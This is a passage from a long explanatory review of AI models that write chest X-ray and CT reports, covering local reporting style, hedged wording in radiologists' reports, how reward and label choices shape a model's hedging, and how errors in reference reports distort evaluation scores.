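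UniRG-CXR also did well on CheXprompt's error counts. About 21.3% of its reports had at most one error, compared with 16.1% for MedVersa and 3.1% for MedGemma. It had four or more errors in 14.8% of reports, compared with 32.3% for MedVersa and 43.5% for MedGemma. But this comparison favors UniRG-CXR because it was trained to reduce the same error count, and both the training and the test treated the radiologist's report as correct.

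The radiologists' evaluation is better evidence because they could see the X-rays. Two were from the United States, one from Canada and one from India, and all had 5 to 10 years of experience. They found 0.29 clinically significant false findings per UniRG-CXR report, compared with 0.43 for MedVersa and 0.53 for MedGemma. Clinically significant omissions were more common, at 0.88 per UniRG-CXR report, compared with 1.18 and 1.28 for the other two models. The radiologists agreed with one another only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.54.

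GPT-5 had the lowest RadCliQ score of the four models on both unfamiliar collections, yet radiologists rated it second and counted almost as few errors in its reports as in UniRG-CXR's. The two rankings used X-rays from different collections, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a likely explanation is that GPT-5 often described the images well in a style that didn't match the references.

The reward contributed to UniRG-CXR's improvement in 1/RadCliQ even without more varied data. When Liu and colleagues compared training methods using the Boston data alone, supervised fine-tuning raised the score from 0.625 to 0.962, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 1.110. The reward's design also mattered, since using a single reward in one step instead of the full two-step method lowered the final model's score by 11.4%.

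Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning reached 0.950. It did slightly better than fine-tuning on label similarity but worse on RadGraph F1 (0.198 compared with 0.236). Liu and colleagues suggest this is because RadGraph F1 is sensitive to specific wording. If so, fine-tuning partly taught the model the vocabulary used in Boston, and the "clinical" reward was higher when the model used it.

These comparisons don't show why the model did well at unfamiliar hospitals. To find out, researchers would have to train a model on the same varied data without reinforcement learning and test it on the same held-out collections. MedVersa and MedGemma can't serve as that comparison because they also differ in their training data and design. The variety of the data could explain much of the model's success, though Microsoft may be right that the results suggest it learns general clinical patterns instead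 of memorizing local styles. RadCliQ is also a poor measure here, since *Reporting Practice Matters* found that its model rankings were typically the most sensitive to style among the clinical metrics.

### Rewriting the references

Developers can also remove much of the local style before training. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation* (Delbrouck, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to rewrite the reports in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus in a single format. Findings became bullet points under up to eight fixed headings, such as "Pleura" and "Cardiovascular", and the impression became a numbered list with the most clinically important item first. GPT-4 also removed comparisons with earlier studies. This produced 184,542 examples for generating findings and 409,927 for generating impressions.

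Five radiologists reviewed 464 of the rewritten reports, but Delbrouck and colleagues acknowledge that checking all of them would be difficult and that GPT-4 may have introduced subtle errors or biases. A rewriting model can impose its own style, and if it consistently misreads a harmless local abbreviation, it introduces a systematic error.

The researchers also tested three models on 1,300 studies from providers in eight US states. Compared with the original test set, the F1 score for diseases in the findings section rose by 0.8 to 2.4 points, even though most measures of wording fell. For impressions, the F1 score fell by 13 to 18 points. Every new report contained at least one abnormality, so the two test sets weren't equally difficult. Still, the difference between sections makes some sense, because an impression depends on what a radiologist chooses to emphasize, and a common format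 can't standardize that judgment.

Rewriting doesn't restore findings that the radiologist left out, either. Delbrouck and colleagues' scoring gives zero to any section that appears in the generated report but not in the reference, even if it is correct.

The best evidence on rewriting reports comes from CT scans. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Astra*, pooled 90,678 scans and reports from five collections. They used a language model to put the findings in a fixed anatomical order, remove statements that something was absent, and reword comparisons with earlier scans. They then compared three versions of their own model, Astra. The table gives the simple average of the disease-label F1 scores across the test collections.

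| Training | Four collections used in training | Six outside collections |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on original reports | 0.407 | 0.270 |
| Fine-tuning on rewritten reports | 0.423 | 0.334 |
| Rewritten reports, then GRPO | 0.467 | 0.439 |

Rewriting raised the average by 0.016 on the familiar collections and 0.064 on the outside ones. Reinforcement learning then added 0.043 and 0.105, respectively. Both steps helped more on the outside collections, as we would expect if local style had been limiting performance there. The results also support Liu and colleagues' claim that a reward can improve transfer beyond what varied data achieve, although Astra's reward differed from theirs. It compared findings within each part of the body and accepted synonyms, so a model was penalized less for using another hospital's terms.

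In a separate test on one of the CT collections, even a reward based only on word overlap raised the disease F1 score from 0.510 to 0.531, while the findings-based reward raised it to 0.548. Word overlap may be less harmful once all the references share a style, because any remaining differences in wording are more likely to reflect different findings.

### Whether models should learn local style

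One argument for learning local style is that the people who use the reports already know it. A referring physician who reads dozens of reports from the same department knows where to look for the main result and what the department's usual phrases mean. Li and colleagues cite poor communication of results as one of the three most common grounds for malpractice suits against radiologists. *Coarse-to-Fine Personalized LLM Impressions for Streamlined Radiology Reports* (2025) argues for adapting impressions to individual radiologists and institutions, partly to reduce the work of writing them.

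A hospital trial of Astra gives this argument some support. Radiologists drafted chest CT reports about 30% faster with the model's help, but readability improved only modestly. Wang and colleagues think this is because the model mainly supplied abnormal findings, and the radiologists still finished the reports using their own templates. A model that used those templates might have saved them more time.

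A universal format also has drawbacks. Delbrouck and colleagues note that many radiologists find structured reporting rigid and less efficient than ordinary prose. *A Survey of Deep Learning-based Radiology Report Generation Using Multimodal Data* (2024) warns that a badly designed template can split related findings into separate categories and make a complicated case harder to understand.

The objection to learning style is that it makes a model look better than it is and can make it less useful elsewhere. On the Boston data, the earlier system PromptMRG scored higher than DEER on BLEU-4 (0.112 versus 0.097). When Lu and colleagues tested both on IU X-Ray without further training, DEER scored higher (0.119 versus 0.098). They conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to overfit the language of the training hospital. A hospital that chose between these systems by their Boston scores might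 pick PromptMRG, only to lose that advantage on its own reports.

Both sides have a point, but they are mostly concerned with different stages. Local style is useful in the finished report, and *Reporting Practice Matters* recommends local references for judging whether a model suits a particular hospital. Neither is a good reason to include style in the reward that teaches a model what to find. Developers could instead train the model on findings and adapt the wording afterward. Li and colleagues describe a similar, earlier system that first extracts the clinical content, then has a language model write it up using examples from a particular radiologist. In more than 75% of cases, human evaluators couldn't distinguish the results from authentic reports.

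Even with an automatic check, o3's rewriting changed the meaning enough to affect treatment in about one pair in 80. Some conventions also determine which findings are reported at all. If a department never comments on old fractures, developers have no descriptions of them to train on, and rewording the reports can't supply them.

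## Hedged and defensive wording

Suppose a radiologist sees a hazy patch at the base of the right lung and dictates, "Right lower lobe opacity, which may represent pneumonia." The patch could be an infection or a part of the lung that has lost its air (atelectasis), and one X-ray often can't show which. If that is why she said "may", the hedge is accurate, and a firm "pneumonia" would be worse. But she could dictate the same sentence when she is fairly sure the patch is harmless, so that a lawyer can't later ask why she never mentioned pneumonia.

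Archived reports often don't record why a sentence was hedged. A model trained on them therefore learns the same wording whether the writer was uncertain or was guarding against blame.

### Doubt and self-protection

McCoubrie (2026), in *The rules of actionable reporting*, uses "hedging" only for evasive statements that avoid commitment, not for honest expressions of uncertainty. The distinction is useful for teaching radiologists, but it depends on motive, which a reader can't see. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* lists several motives, including real doubt, fear of legal trouble and a wish to soften the news. A radiologist could write "possibly" for any of these reasons. Brady adds that radiologists insert such language "consciously or otherwise", so even the writer may not know the motive.

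The most direct evidence that fear of litigation changes wording comes from *Sonographers' perspectives towards the increase in medico-legal litigation* (Watkin-Bennett and White, 2026), a study based on interviews with six people who perform and report ultrasound scans for Britain's National Health Service. All six said this fear affected how they worked, and many felt pushed toward ambiguous reports. One said, "If medical legal wasn't an issue, I would be more decisive". Six volunteers recruited through social media can't show how common this is, and none of them was reporting chest X-rays.

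Larger studies are less specific. In a survey of emergency physicians in Türkiye, *Medical Malpractice Stress Syndrome, Malpractice-Related Anxiety, and Defensive Medicine Practices*, more than four-fifths said that malpractice concerns influenced their record keeping, but that could mean fuller notes instead of vaguer ones. *Defensive healthcare practice*, a systematic review of interview studies, found that clinicians most often explained defensive behavior by fear of lawsuits, complaints or professional sanctions, though relatively few described experiencing any of these themselves. *A qualitative interview study of Australian physicians on defensive practice* also identifies protecting one's reputation as a motive, but it covers unnecessary tests and referrals, not wording. If clinicians fear more than lawsuits, and often without having faced one, a hospital's lawsuit record may be a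 poor guide to how defensively its staff write.

None of these studies estimates what share of the hedges in an archive is defensive. McCoubrie cites evidence that defensive hedging doesn't protect radiologists from liability. Archived reports may therefore contain hedges that made them less clear without protecting the radiologists who wrote them.

### How often radiologists hedge

In *UR2-MLLM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched 276,778 MIMIC-CXR reports for 35 hedging terms and found 155,542 uses, or about one for every two reports. The collection has only 227,835 imaging studies, so they apparently counted some reports more than once. "Likely", "may" and "appears" made up almost half of the total. The listed terms don't always express doubt, since a radiologist who writes that the heart "appears enlarged" may be sure that it is.

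*Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,473 annotated reports from the same collection. About one finding in seven was tentative. The most common hedging word was "or", as when a radiologist gives two possible explanations for one shadow. That looks more like an ordinary list of possible diagnoses than self-protection.

Hedging is concentrated in certain findings. In their style study, Li and colleagues also counted the labels that CheXbert assigned to the CheXpert Plus reports. The last column gives the uncertain labels as a share of all reports that mention the finding.

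| Finding | Positive | Negative | Uncertain | Uncertain share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 4,847 | 3,322 | 19,367 | 70% |
| Atelectasis | 33,851 | 727 | 34,401 | 50% |
| Consolidation | 13,702 | 31,452 | 26,627 | 37% |
| Pleural effusion | 89,267 | 36,290 | 7,614 | 6% |
| Pneumothorax | 17,879 | 58,631 | 2,418 | 3% |

For every report that firmly diagnoses pneumonia, four others leave the diagnosis open. Real doubt explains this pattern fairly well, because doctors diagnose pneumonia partly from symptoms and blood tests, which an X-ray doesn't show. If fear of lawsuits were the main cause of hedging, we might expect radiologists to hedge often about pneumothorax, which can kill a patient quickly, yet they are firm about it 97% of the time. Still, we can't rule out from these counts that many of the 19,367 pneumonia hedges are defensive.

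The uncertain label also covers more than hedges. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the 14 labels, gives the example "heart size is stable". The radiologist may be sure of this, but the sentence doesn't show whether the heart was enlarged to begin with.

### What happens when software labels a hedge

Irvin and colleagues' labeling software applies its rules to each mention of a condition in a fixed order. It checks for phrases like "cannot exclude" first, because a rule that treats "exclude" as a denial would otherwise turn "cannot exclude pneumothorax" into "no pneumothorax". If a report mentions a condition several times, one firm statement that it is present makes the label positive, and a hedge counts only if there is no such statement.

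A developer designing a reward then has to decide how to score "uncertain". For example, with "may represent pneumonia" as the reference, an output could get 1 point if its label matches and 0 if it doesn't.

| Treatment of "uncertain" | Firm output ("pneumonia") | Hedged output ("may represent pneumonia") | Denial ("no pneumonia") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as present | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Counts as absent | 0 | 1 | 1 |
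| Is a class of its own | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Case left out | no score | no score | no score |

The hedged output always scores at least as well as the firm one here, because the reference is hedged. But training also includes similar X-rays that a radiologist described firmly. Suppose the model can't predict from the image which kind of report its output will be compared with, and that the reports follow the CheXpert Plus mix for pneumonia: 70% uncertain, 18% positive and 12% negative. If a hedged output gets no credit under the last scheme, the average rewards are as follows.

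| Treatment of "uncertain" | Always firm | Always hedged | Always deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as present | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Counts as absent | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Is a class of its own | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Hedged references left out | 0.59 | 0 | 0.41 |

If uncertainty is a separate class, the model gets the highest reward by hedging every time, even though the radiologists hedged only 70% of the time. Reinforcement learning favors whatever scores best on average, so it can make a common habit universal. Supervised fine-tuning wouldn't create this incentive, because it trains the model to match the archive's proportions. A model trained this way that couldn't tell the cases apart would hedge in about 70% of its reports.

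The other choices distort the model's wording in different ways. If a hedged finding counts as present, as in the MRG-R1 reward described earlier, this part of the reward doesn't penalize the model for dropping every "may", and whether it does so depends on other parts, such as word overlap. If a hedged finding counts as absent, "no pneumonia" scores the same as "possible pneumonia", so the reward gives the model no reason to mention the possibility. Leaving out the hedged references teaches the model to give definite answers on the kind of X-ray where radiologists usually hedge.

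Leaving cases out also changes which patients the model learns from. *Understanding the performance and reliability of NLP tools*, a comparison of programs that extract stroke diagnoses from scan reports, found that reports on younger people often used uncertain language. A developer who discarded hedged reports from such an archive would lose a disproportionate share of younger patients. Excluding such reports is not unusual. *Automated Extraction of Postoperative Cancer Recurrence and Metastasis* notes that earlier studies in its field generally either forced borderline reports into two categories or excluded them.

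No single way of labeling hedged findings works for every condition. Irvin and colleagues trained image classifiers with each method and tested them on 200 imaging studies that three radiologists had labeled from the images. They scored the classifiers by AUC, for which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For atelectasis, the AUC was 0.858 when hedges counted as present and 0.811 when they counted as absent. For consolidation, counting hedges as absent scored higher, at 0.932 compared with 0.899. The confidence intervals overlap, but a plausible reading is that hedged atelectasis is usually present, while hedged consolidation often isn't.

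In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) put bounds on how much this choice can matter. They compared labels that a radiologist assigned from 500 reports with the majority view of five radiologists who saw only the images. For atelectasis, the F1 score was 0.595 if they resolved every uncertain label to match the image readers' answer, and 0.230 if they resolved every one to contradict it. For an enlarged heart, the range was only 0.422 to 0.463 because fewer labels were uncertain.

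A language-model judge can grade certainty separately instead of making it part of a label. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) has its judge compare findings on ten attributes, including how definite the statement is. Most differences in certainty can count as minor, but any hedge on a critical finding in the reference makes the match incorrect. Used as a reward, this rule would push a model toward firm statements about immediate threats to life, which is sensible only if the radiologist was right to be firm.

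Hedges can also change before anyone assigns a label. Developers who use a language model to rewrite references in a common style risk turning "may" into "is". *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies this distortion. Its test material includes 800 MIMIC-CXR reports that each contain at least one uncertain sentence.

### Checking hedges against what the patient had

Researchers can't tell from the text alone whether a hedge was justified, but they can sometimes tell from later evidence. A writer is calibrated if the findings she gives a 30% chance turn out to be present 30% of the time. To test a verbal hedge this way, researchers need to know what probability readers attach to the phrase and how often the finding was present when writers used it.

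Suppose 200 reports call pneumonia "possible", which readers take to mean 30%, and CT scans find it in 80 of those patients. The true rate is 40%, so the radiologists were underconfident by 10 points. Another 100 reports call it "likely", which readers take to mean 75%, and the scans find it in 55. Here the radiologists were overconfident by 20 points. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases:

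(200/300) × 0.10 + (100/300) × 0.20 ≈ 0.13.

Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, ran such a test on 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They treated each certainty phrase as a range of probabilities, based on a survey of radiologists, and used the CT report as the correct answer. The radiologists tended to be underconfident with phrases like "possibly" and overconfident with "likely". They were generally underconfident about atelectasis and overconfident about more ambiguous conditions such as infection.

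Individual radiologists also differed in which phrases they preferred and how well calibrated they were. Two radiologists can use "possible" for quite different risks, but the public archives don't identify who wrote each report, so a model trained on them has to learn one meaning for both.

The CT comparison has weaknesses. A CT report is another archived record, with hedges of its own. Doctors may also order a CT because the X-ray was unclear, so patients who had both may differ from those who had only an X-ray.

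Calibration can raise suspicion about a phrase, but it can't prove a motive. If 300 reports said "cannot exclude pneumonia" and scans found it in six, the phrase would convey little information, though the radiologists might still have written it to protect patients from a rare but dangerous mistake. Good calibration doesn't prove that a hedge is useful, either. If 10% of a clinic's patients have pneumonia, a radiologist who wrote "10% chance of pneumonia" on every report would be perfectly calibrated but would tell her colleagues nothing about any particular patient.

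It is hard to establish what readers take a phrase to mean, which is the first half of the test. *Communication in radiology* cites a study in which radiologists and referring physicians agreed poorly on how to rank 15 terms by certainty. Rabaey and colleagues instead had four language models compare sentences in pairs, and used the results to rank 42 phrases. Six doctors then judged 50 pairs of phrases and agreed with the ranking on 78% of them on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

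Rabaey and colleagues convert a sentence's place in the ranking to a probability, which would allow a finer reward than three labels do. But the probability reflects how sure the radiologist sounds, so a reward based on it would still teach the model to sound equally sure, whether or not the finding was there.

### Training a model to hedge

Chen and colleagues trained UR2-MLLM, a report-writing model, to express uncertainty and then re-examine the uncertain part of the X-ray. They first trained it on about 101,000 images to list the regions that radiologists had described with a hedge. They then used 1,909 examples of written-out reasoning, in which another language model had rewritten selected sentences to include a hedge from a fixed list, such as "may" or "appears", followed by a command to re-examine the region. The summary after this second look also had to contain a hedge, even if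 it confirmed the finding. If the rewriting failed twice, a simple program inserted "may" or "which may".

The last stage, GRPO, used a reward that covered the report's format, agreement with the radiologist's findings, the coherence of the reasoning, and whether the re-examined region suited the text that followed. The reward did not score hedging directly, but the model could earn the last component only by re-examining a region, and it had learned from its training examples to hedge before doing so.

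Chen and colleagues counted hedging phrases on 200 test cases. The table gives uses per 1,000 words.

| Phrase | Radiologists | After fine-tuning | After GRPO without the region reward | After full GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "appears" | 2.03 | 4.34 | 6.65 | 8.11 |
| "suggestive of" | 0.49 | 2.17 | 2.77 | 4.74 |

After full training, these two phrases alone appeared almost 13 times per 1,000 words, while all 35 hedging terms together appeared fewer than 12 times per 1,000 words in the full set of MIMIC-CXR reports. Fine-tuning started the increase, which is unsurprising given the rewritten examples, and GRPO then roughly doubled the rate. The region reward can't be the whole explanation, because both phrases also became more common without it.

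It's unclear how much of this hedging would reach a doctor. The model writes out its reasoning before the impression, and the paper doesn't specify whether the counts include that reasoning. If they do, some of the extra hedges come from text that has no counterpart in a radiologist's report.

The extra hedging followed the radiologists' own doubts only loosely. By Chen and colleagues' count, 35% of the test X-rays called for a second look. Before GRPO, the model took one on 25.5% of X-rays and caught 25.6% of those that called for it, about what it would have achieved by choosing at random. Afterward it looked again on 51.6% and caught 64.3%, which is better than chance but not by much. (An appendix gives the final rate of second looks as 74.5%.)

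Chen and colleagues write that GRPO gave "better-calibrated hedging", and refer to a calibration analysis for each finding. The paper contains no such analysis. It reports scores from GPT-4o, which compared 50 outputs per model with the radiologists' reports and rated the outputs' use of hedges from 1 to 5. The average was 2.38 after fine-tuning and 2.56 after GRPO, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4o wasn't given the X-rays, and nobody checked how often a finding that the model called "possible" was present. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hedging words are a coarse signal of uncertainty, and suggest radiologists' confidence ratings or calibrated probabilities as a better basis.

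UR2-MLLM shows that hedging can rise well above its rate in the archive during reinforcement learning, but the model's developers had deliberately taught it to hedge. It is still unknown whether hedging also rises this way under an ordinary reward based on reports. Researchers could test this by counting hedged findings before and after GRPO under each treatment of the uncertain label, but nobody seems to have published the results of such a test.

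It would be harder to show that the extra hedges were defensive. Radiologists who fear lawsuits may write "cannot exclude pneumonia" on the kinds of films where pneumonia is almost never found. A model trained on their reports can learn only that pattern, not the motive behind it. To detect the pattern, researchers would need to check both the radiologists' hedges and the model's against later scans of the same patients.

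## Factual errors in the record and why tests miss them

A report that puts a collapsed lung on the wrong side of the chest is wrong, whereas a hedge may be justified. Estimates of how often radiologists make factual mistakes range from about 3% to 90%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers count them. A developer has to work out what each figure measures before using it to decide how far to trust an archive.

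### How often radiologists are wrong

Most studies measure disagreement between readings. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging*, a review that also covers human radiology, defines a discrepancy as a difference between two readings and an error as a reading that is incorrect by a suitable standard. Surgery or an autopsy can supply that standard, but researchers seldom have results from either.

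The most familiar figure is that radiologists make errors in 3 to 5% of their everyday work. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* (Alzughaibi, 2026), a test of the RadVLM model, gives this as the rate of day-to-day discrepancies. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, takes the figure from Leonard Berlin, who has written extensively on radiologists' errors and on malpractice. Berlin's figure is itself an average. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* puts the rate at about 4%, citing work on radiologists in private practice.

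Robinson's 1999 study of X-rays from an emergency department is the closest match among the original studies that Brady lists. Two readers had major disagreements on 5 to 9% of the films, and Robinson estimated from this that each was wrong on 3 to 6%. The logic is roughly that if each reader errs on 3% of films, and they seldom err on the same one, they will disagree on nearly 6%. This method can't detect films that both readers got wrong.

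The figure sometimes changes meaning as researchers repeat it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* that error rates can reach 15 to 20%, and that 3 to 5% of those errors put patients at risk. Berlin gave the 3 to 5% as a share of all readings, but here it has apparently become a share of the errors. In that version, at most one report in 100 would contain a dangerous mistake.

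The other famous figure, about 30%, goes back to Garland, who began studying radiologists' mistakes in the late 1940s. According to *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, he found that they misread 33% of films that contained an abnormality, judged against a group of experts. *Let us talk about mistakes* instead says that his 1959 study of 5,000 chest X-rays measured disagreement, which was 30% between readers and 21% when the same reader looked twice.

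An archive of radiologists' readings can be wrong on 33% of abnormal films but only 4% of all films. This would happen if 12% of films showed an abnormality and radiologists misread a third of those but none of the rest.

The highest rates come from studies that look back at the old films of patients later found to be ill. In a 1983 study that Brady cites, 90% of the lung cancers found by X-ray screening were visible in retrospect on earlier films. But a shadow is easier to see once you know where the tumor is. In a 1993 study of old mammograms from women later diagnosed with breast cancer, reviewers saw signs of cancer in 41% of the films when they read them blind and in 75% when they knew about the later diagnosis.

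Experts also disagree with themselves. In 2010, three experienced radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital reread 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans, half of which they had originally reported themselves. Their new readings differed in a major way from their colleagues' reports in 26% of cases and from their own earlier reports in 32%. A single expert paid to reread an archive would change many of the references, but it isn't clear that the new ones would be much more accurate.

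### Errors in the reports that developers use

*CXR-LLaVA*, a paper on another report-writing model, includes radiologists' ratings of 150 reference reports from IU X-Ray, a standard test collection from Indiana that Lu and colleagues used to test DEER. The radiologists rated 54% acceptable as written, 30% acceptable after minor revision, 4% in need of major revision, and 12% unacceptable. About one in six reference reports in this sample therefore had serious problems, though "unacceptable" can mean incomplete as well as false.

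Some mistakes in radiology reports can be found without looking at the image. Two senior radiologists working with Wang and colleagues read the text of 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming, China, and found at least one such error in 4.6% of them. In one type of error, the description mentions a "clear fracture line" but the conclusion rules out a definite fracture. In another, 5 mm is written as 5 cm. A senior colleague had already reviewed all of these reports as part of the hospital's routine.

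The reviewers never saw the images, so the 4.6% does not measure the same thing as the everyday error rate, though the two numbers are similar. The reviewers could not tell from a report that the radiologist had overlooked a nodule. Brady attributes 60 to 80% of radiologists' errors to such failures of perception, so proofreading an archive can find only a minority of its mistakes.

The version of a report that the archive keeps also matters. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants disagreed with 14.5% of 993 reports that trainees had written on call. In 5.6% of cases, the disagreement was serious enough to change the patient's treatment. A developer who exports the provisional text instead of the corrected one inherits those mistakes.

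### How copying spreads an error

Doctors often start a new note by copying an old one. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) compared more than 104 million clinical notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation. About half of the duplicated text came from the same author's notes and half from other people's.

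That figure measures copying, not error. Much of the copied text is presumably still true, and Steinkamp and colleagues suggest that duplication is an adaptive response to how record systems work. Copying is a problem when the text describes something that can change. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* gives physical examinations as an example. If a doctor copies yesterday's examination, today's note may describe the lungs as clear even though nobody has listened to them since.

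Suppose a doctor records a penicillin allergy that the patient doesn't have, and nine later notes repeat it. The archive now contains ten wrong references. They agree with one another, so a developer who looks for contradictions between notes won't find any.

When a random mistake puts a false allergy in a patient's record and the error is copied into later notes, a model given the earlier notes can predict the copies, and it gets full marks for repeating the false allergy. The same error can also appear in both the training and test sets if the developer doesn't keep each patient's notes together when splitting the data.

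Radiologists can pass on errors without copying any text. Brady cites a review of 1,269 radiology errors at a US Army medical center, in which 6% came from relying uncritically on the previous report.

### How a worse model can get a higher score

Suppose a test covers 100 findings, each either present or absent, and the references are wrong about ten of them. A perfect model disagrees with those ten references, so it scores 90. A model that repeats six of the ten errors and gets everything else right scores 96, because it agrees with the 90 correct references and six of the wrong ones, but it is right about only 94 findings.

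| Model | Findings it gets right | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100 | 90 |
| Repeats six of the reference errors | 94 | 96 |
| Makes six mistakes where the references are correct | 94 | 84 |
| Repeats all ten reference errors | 90 | 100 |

The two models in the middle are equally accurate, but their scores differ by 12 points because one makes the same mistakes as the references and the other makes different ones. The model with the highest score is the least accurate of the four.

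If the references are wrong on a share e of the findings, and a model repeats a share c of those errors, then

test score − true accuracy = e(2c − 1).

The test therefore overstates a model's accuracy when the model repeats more than half of the reference errors. In the example, a model can score above 90 only by repeating some of those errors, and one that scores 96 must have repeated at least six. A score of 96% is suspect if an independent check finds that 10% of the test's references are wrong.

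Whether this happens depends on the kind of error. If the ten errors in the example were random, a perfect model would still score 90, and a model that made its own random mistakes on 6% of findings would score about 85. Both scores would be too low, but the better model would still score higher.

Systematic errors can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Developers usually split one archive into a training set and a test set, so a model that learns the errors in training gains points for repeating them on the test.

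### Comparing reports without knowing who wrote them

A blinded comparison avoids this problem by having experts look at the X-ray and judge the original and generated reports by the same standard, without knowing which is which.

Tanno, Barrett and colleagues used this method to test Flamingo-CXR, a Google model, in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023). They recruited 16 certified radiologists in India and chose 554 cases, some from the Boston archive and some from a group of Indian hospitals. Two radiologists judged each case. In one task, the radiologists saw both reports and chose the more useful one, or neither. In another, they saw a single report, marked and corrected any passage they disagreed with, and noted whether the error was clinically significant, meaning it could harm the patient or affect treatment.

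On abnormal X-rays from Boston, the raters found 0.10 clinically significant errors per original report and 0.29 per generated report. On abnormal X-rays from India, they found 0.11 and 0.09, so the model made slightly fewer errors than the radiologists whose reports it was trained on. That can happen if many of the radiologists' errors were random and averaged out in training.

The design may also have helped the model. Raters saw only a single frontal X-ray, while the original radiologists had earlier scans and the patient's history. Tanno and colleagues acknowledge that some "incorrect findings" were references to images that the raters couldn't see. A radiologist who correctly wrote that an effusion had grown could therefore be marked wrong.

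The final version of the study, *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation*, appeared in *Nature Medicine* with results from a different panel. It groups the cases from the Indian hospitals by which report contained a clinically significant error.

| Reports with a clinically significant error | Share of in/outpatient cases |
|---|---|
| Both reports | 24.8% |
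| Only the Flamingo-CXR report | 22.8% |
| Only the radiologist's report | 14.0% |
| Neither report | 38.4% |

In the 14.0% of cases where only the radiologist's report had a significant error, an ordinary test would mark the model down for disagreeing with a mistake. The 24.8% of cases where both reports had one could be worse, because if both made the same mistake, the test would reward the model for it. In total, 38.8% of the radiologists' reports and 47.6% of the model's had a significant error. If these errors were independent, both reports would be wrong in about 18% of cases, so errors coincided more often than expected. This could be because some films are hard for everyone, some raters are strict, or the model learned the radiologists' mistakes, but the percentages don't show which.

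The error rate depends heavily on the panel. The earlier panel found clinically significant errors in only 8.1% of the original reports on abnormal X-rays from India. The samples and counting methods may also have differed, but the change from 8% to 39% is much larger than the gap between the model and the radiologists in either version.

The model did better on raters' preferences. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, reports that at least half of the raters considered the generated report as good as the original or better in 233 of 300 cases from one collection (77.7%) and 170 of 303 from the other (56.1%). A generated report can evidently contain a significant error and still be no worse than the archived one.

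### An acceptable report can still miss a lot

ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (June 2026) reported that 88.4% of AI-generated reports were clinically acceptable, compared with 89.2% of radiologists' reports. The figures come from a study that Eui Jin Hwang of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues published in *Radiology* in September 2025. Seven thoracic radiologists assessed the reports without a reference report for comparison, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*.

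The AI and radiologists' reports nearly tied only when the raters accepted reports that needed minor revision. When the raters allowed no revision, 66.8% of the AI reports passed, compared with 75.7% of the radiologists' reports.

The study also measured how well each set of reports identified X-rays with abnormalities that call for referral. The radiologists' reports identified 59.4% of these X-rays and the AI reports 81.2%. The AI reports also had more false alarms, with a specificity of 81.0% compared with 93.6% for the radiologists' reports. Radiologists may have seen some of the abnormalities missing from their reports and decided that they weren't worth reporting.

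Given these figures, a reference-based test could be badly wrong. Suppose half of the X-rays in a test have a referable abnormality, and the developer treats the radiologists' reports as correct. A perfect model would appear to raise false alarms on 30% of the X-rays that the reports describe as normal, because those patients have an abnormality that the reports don't mention.

### Where blinded comparison fails

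Blinded review avoids assuming that the archived report is right, but experts still have to agree on what is wrong. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) used blinded review to evaluate MAIRA-X, a model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. Nine radiologists took part, and three reviewed the original and generated reports for each of 561 imaging studies, with instructions to ignore style. On average, they found critical errors in 3.0% of the original reports and 4.6% of the generated ones, and at least one error of any kind in about 15% and 21%, respectively.

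For more than 80% of the errors, only one of the three reviewers had objected. The three most senior radiologists then re-examined every case in which anyone had flagged a critical error and decided by majority vote. The critical error rate fell to 1.2% for the original reports and 3.1% for the generated ones.

The second review removed a similar amount from each rate (1.8 and 1.5 percentage points), as we would expect if individual reviewers raise false alarms equally often for both kinds of report. Those false alarms had made the model look closer to the radiologists than it was. Its critical error rate was 1.5 times theirs before the second review and 2.6 times afterward. The second review could only lower the rates, though, because it didn't cover critical errors that all three original reviewers had missed.

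The rater's expertise also affects how many errors a test finds. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators with different levels of experience judged 70 pairs of answers to questions about drug treatment, one from a physician and one from a chatbot. The expert found factual errors in 17.1% of the physicians' answers, while the beginner found them in 5.7%. A comparison that relies on inexperienced raters may therefore miss many of the errors in the professionals' texts.

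The result also depends on which question the experts are asked, so a developer can quote whichever figure suits its purpose. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, the paper on MedGemma, experts compared the model's reports with the originals. They rated the generated report as equal or superior for 68% of normal X-rays and 49% of abnormal ones, but thought 81% of the generated reports would lead to the same clinical decision as the original or a better one.

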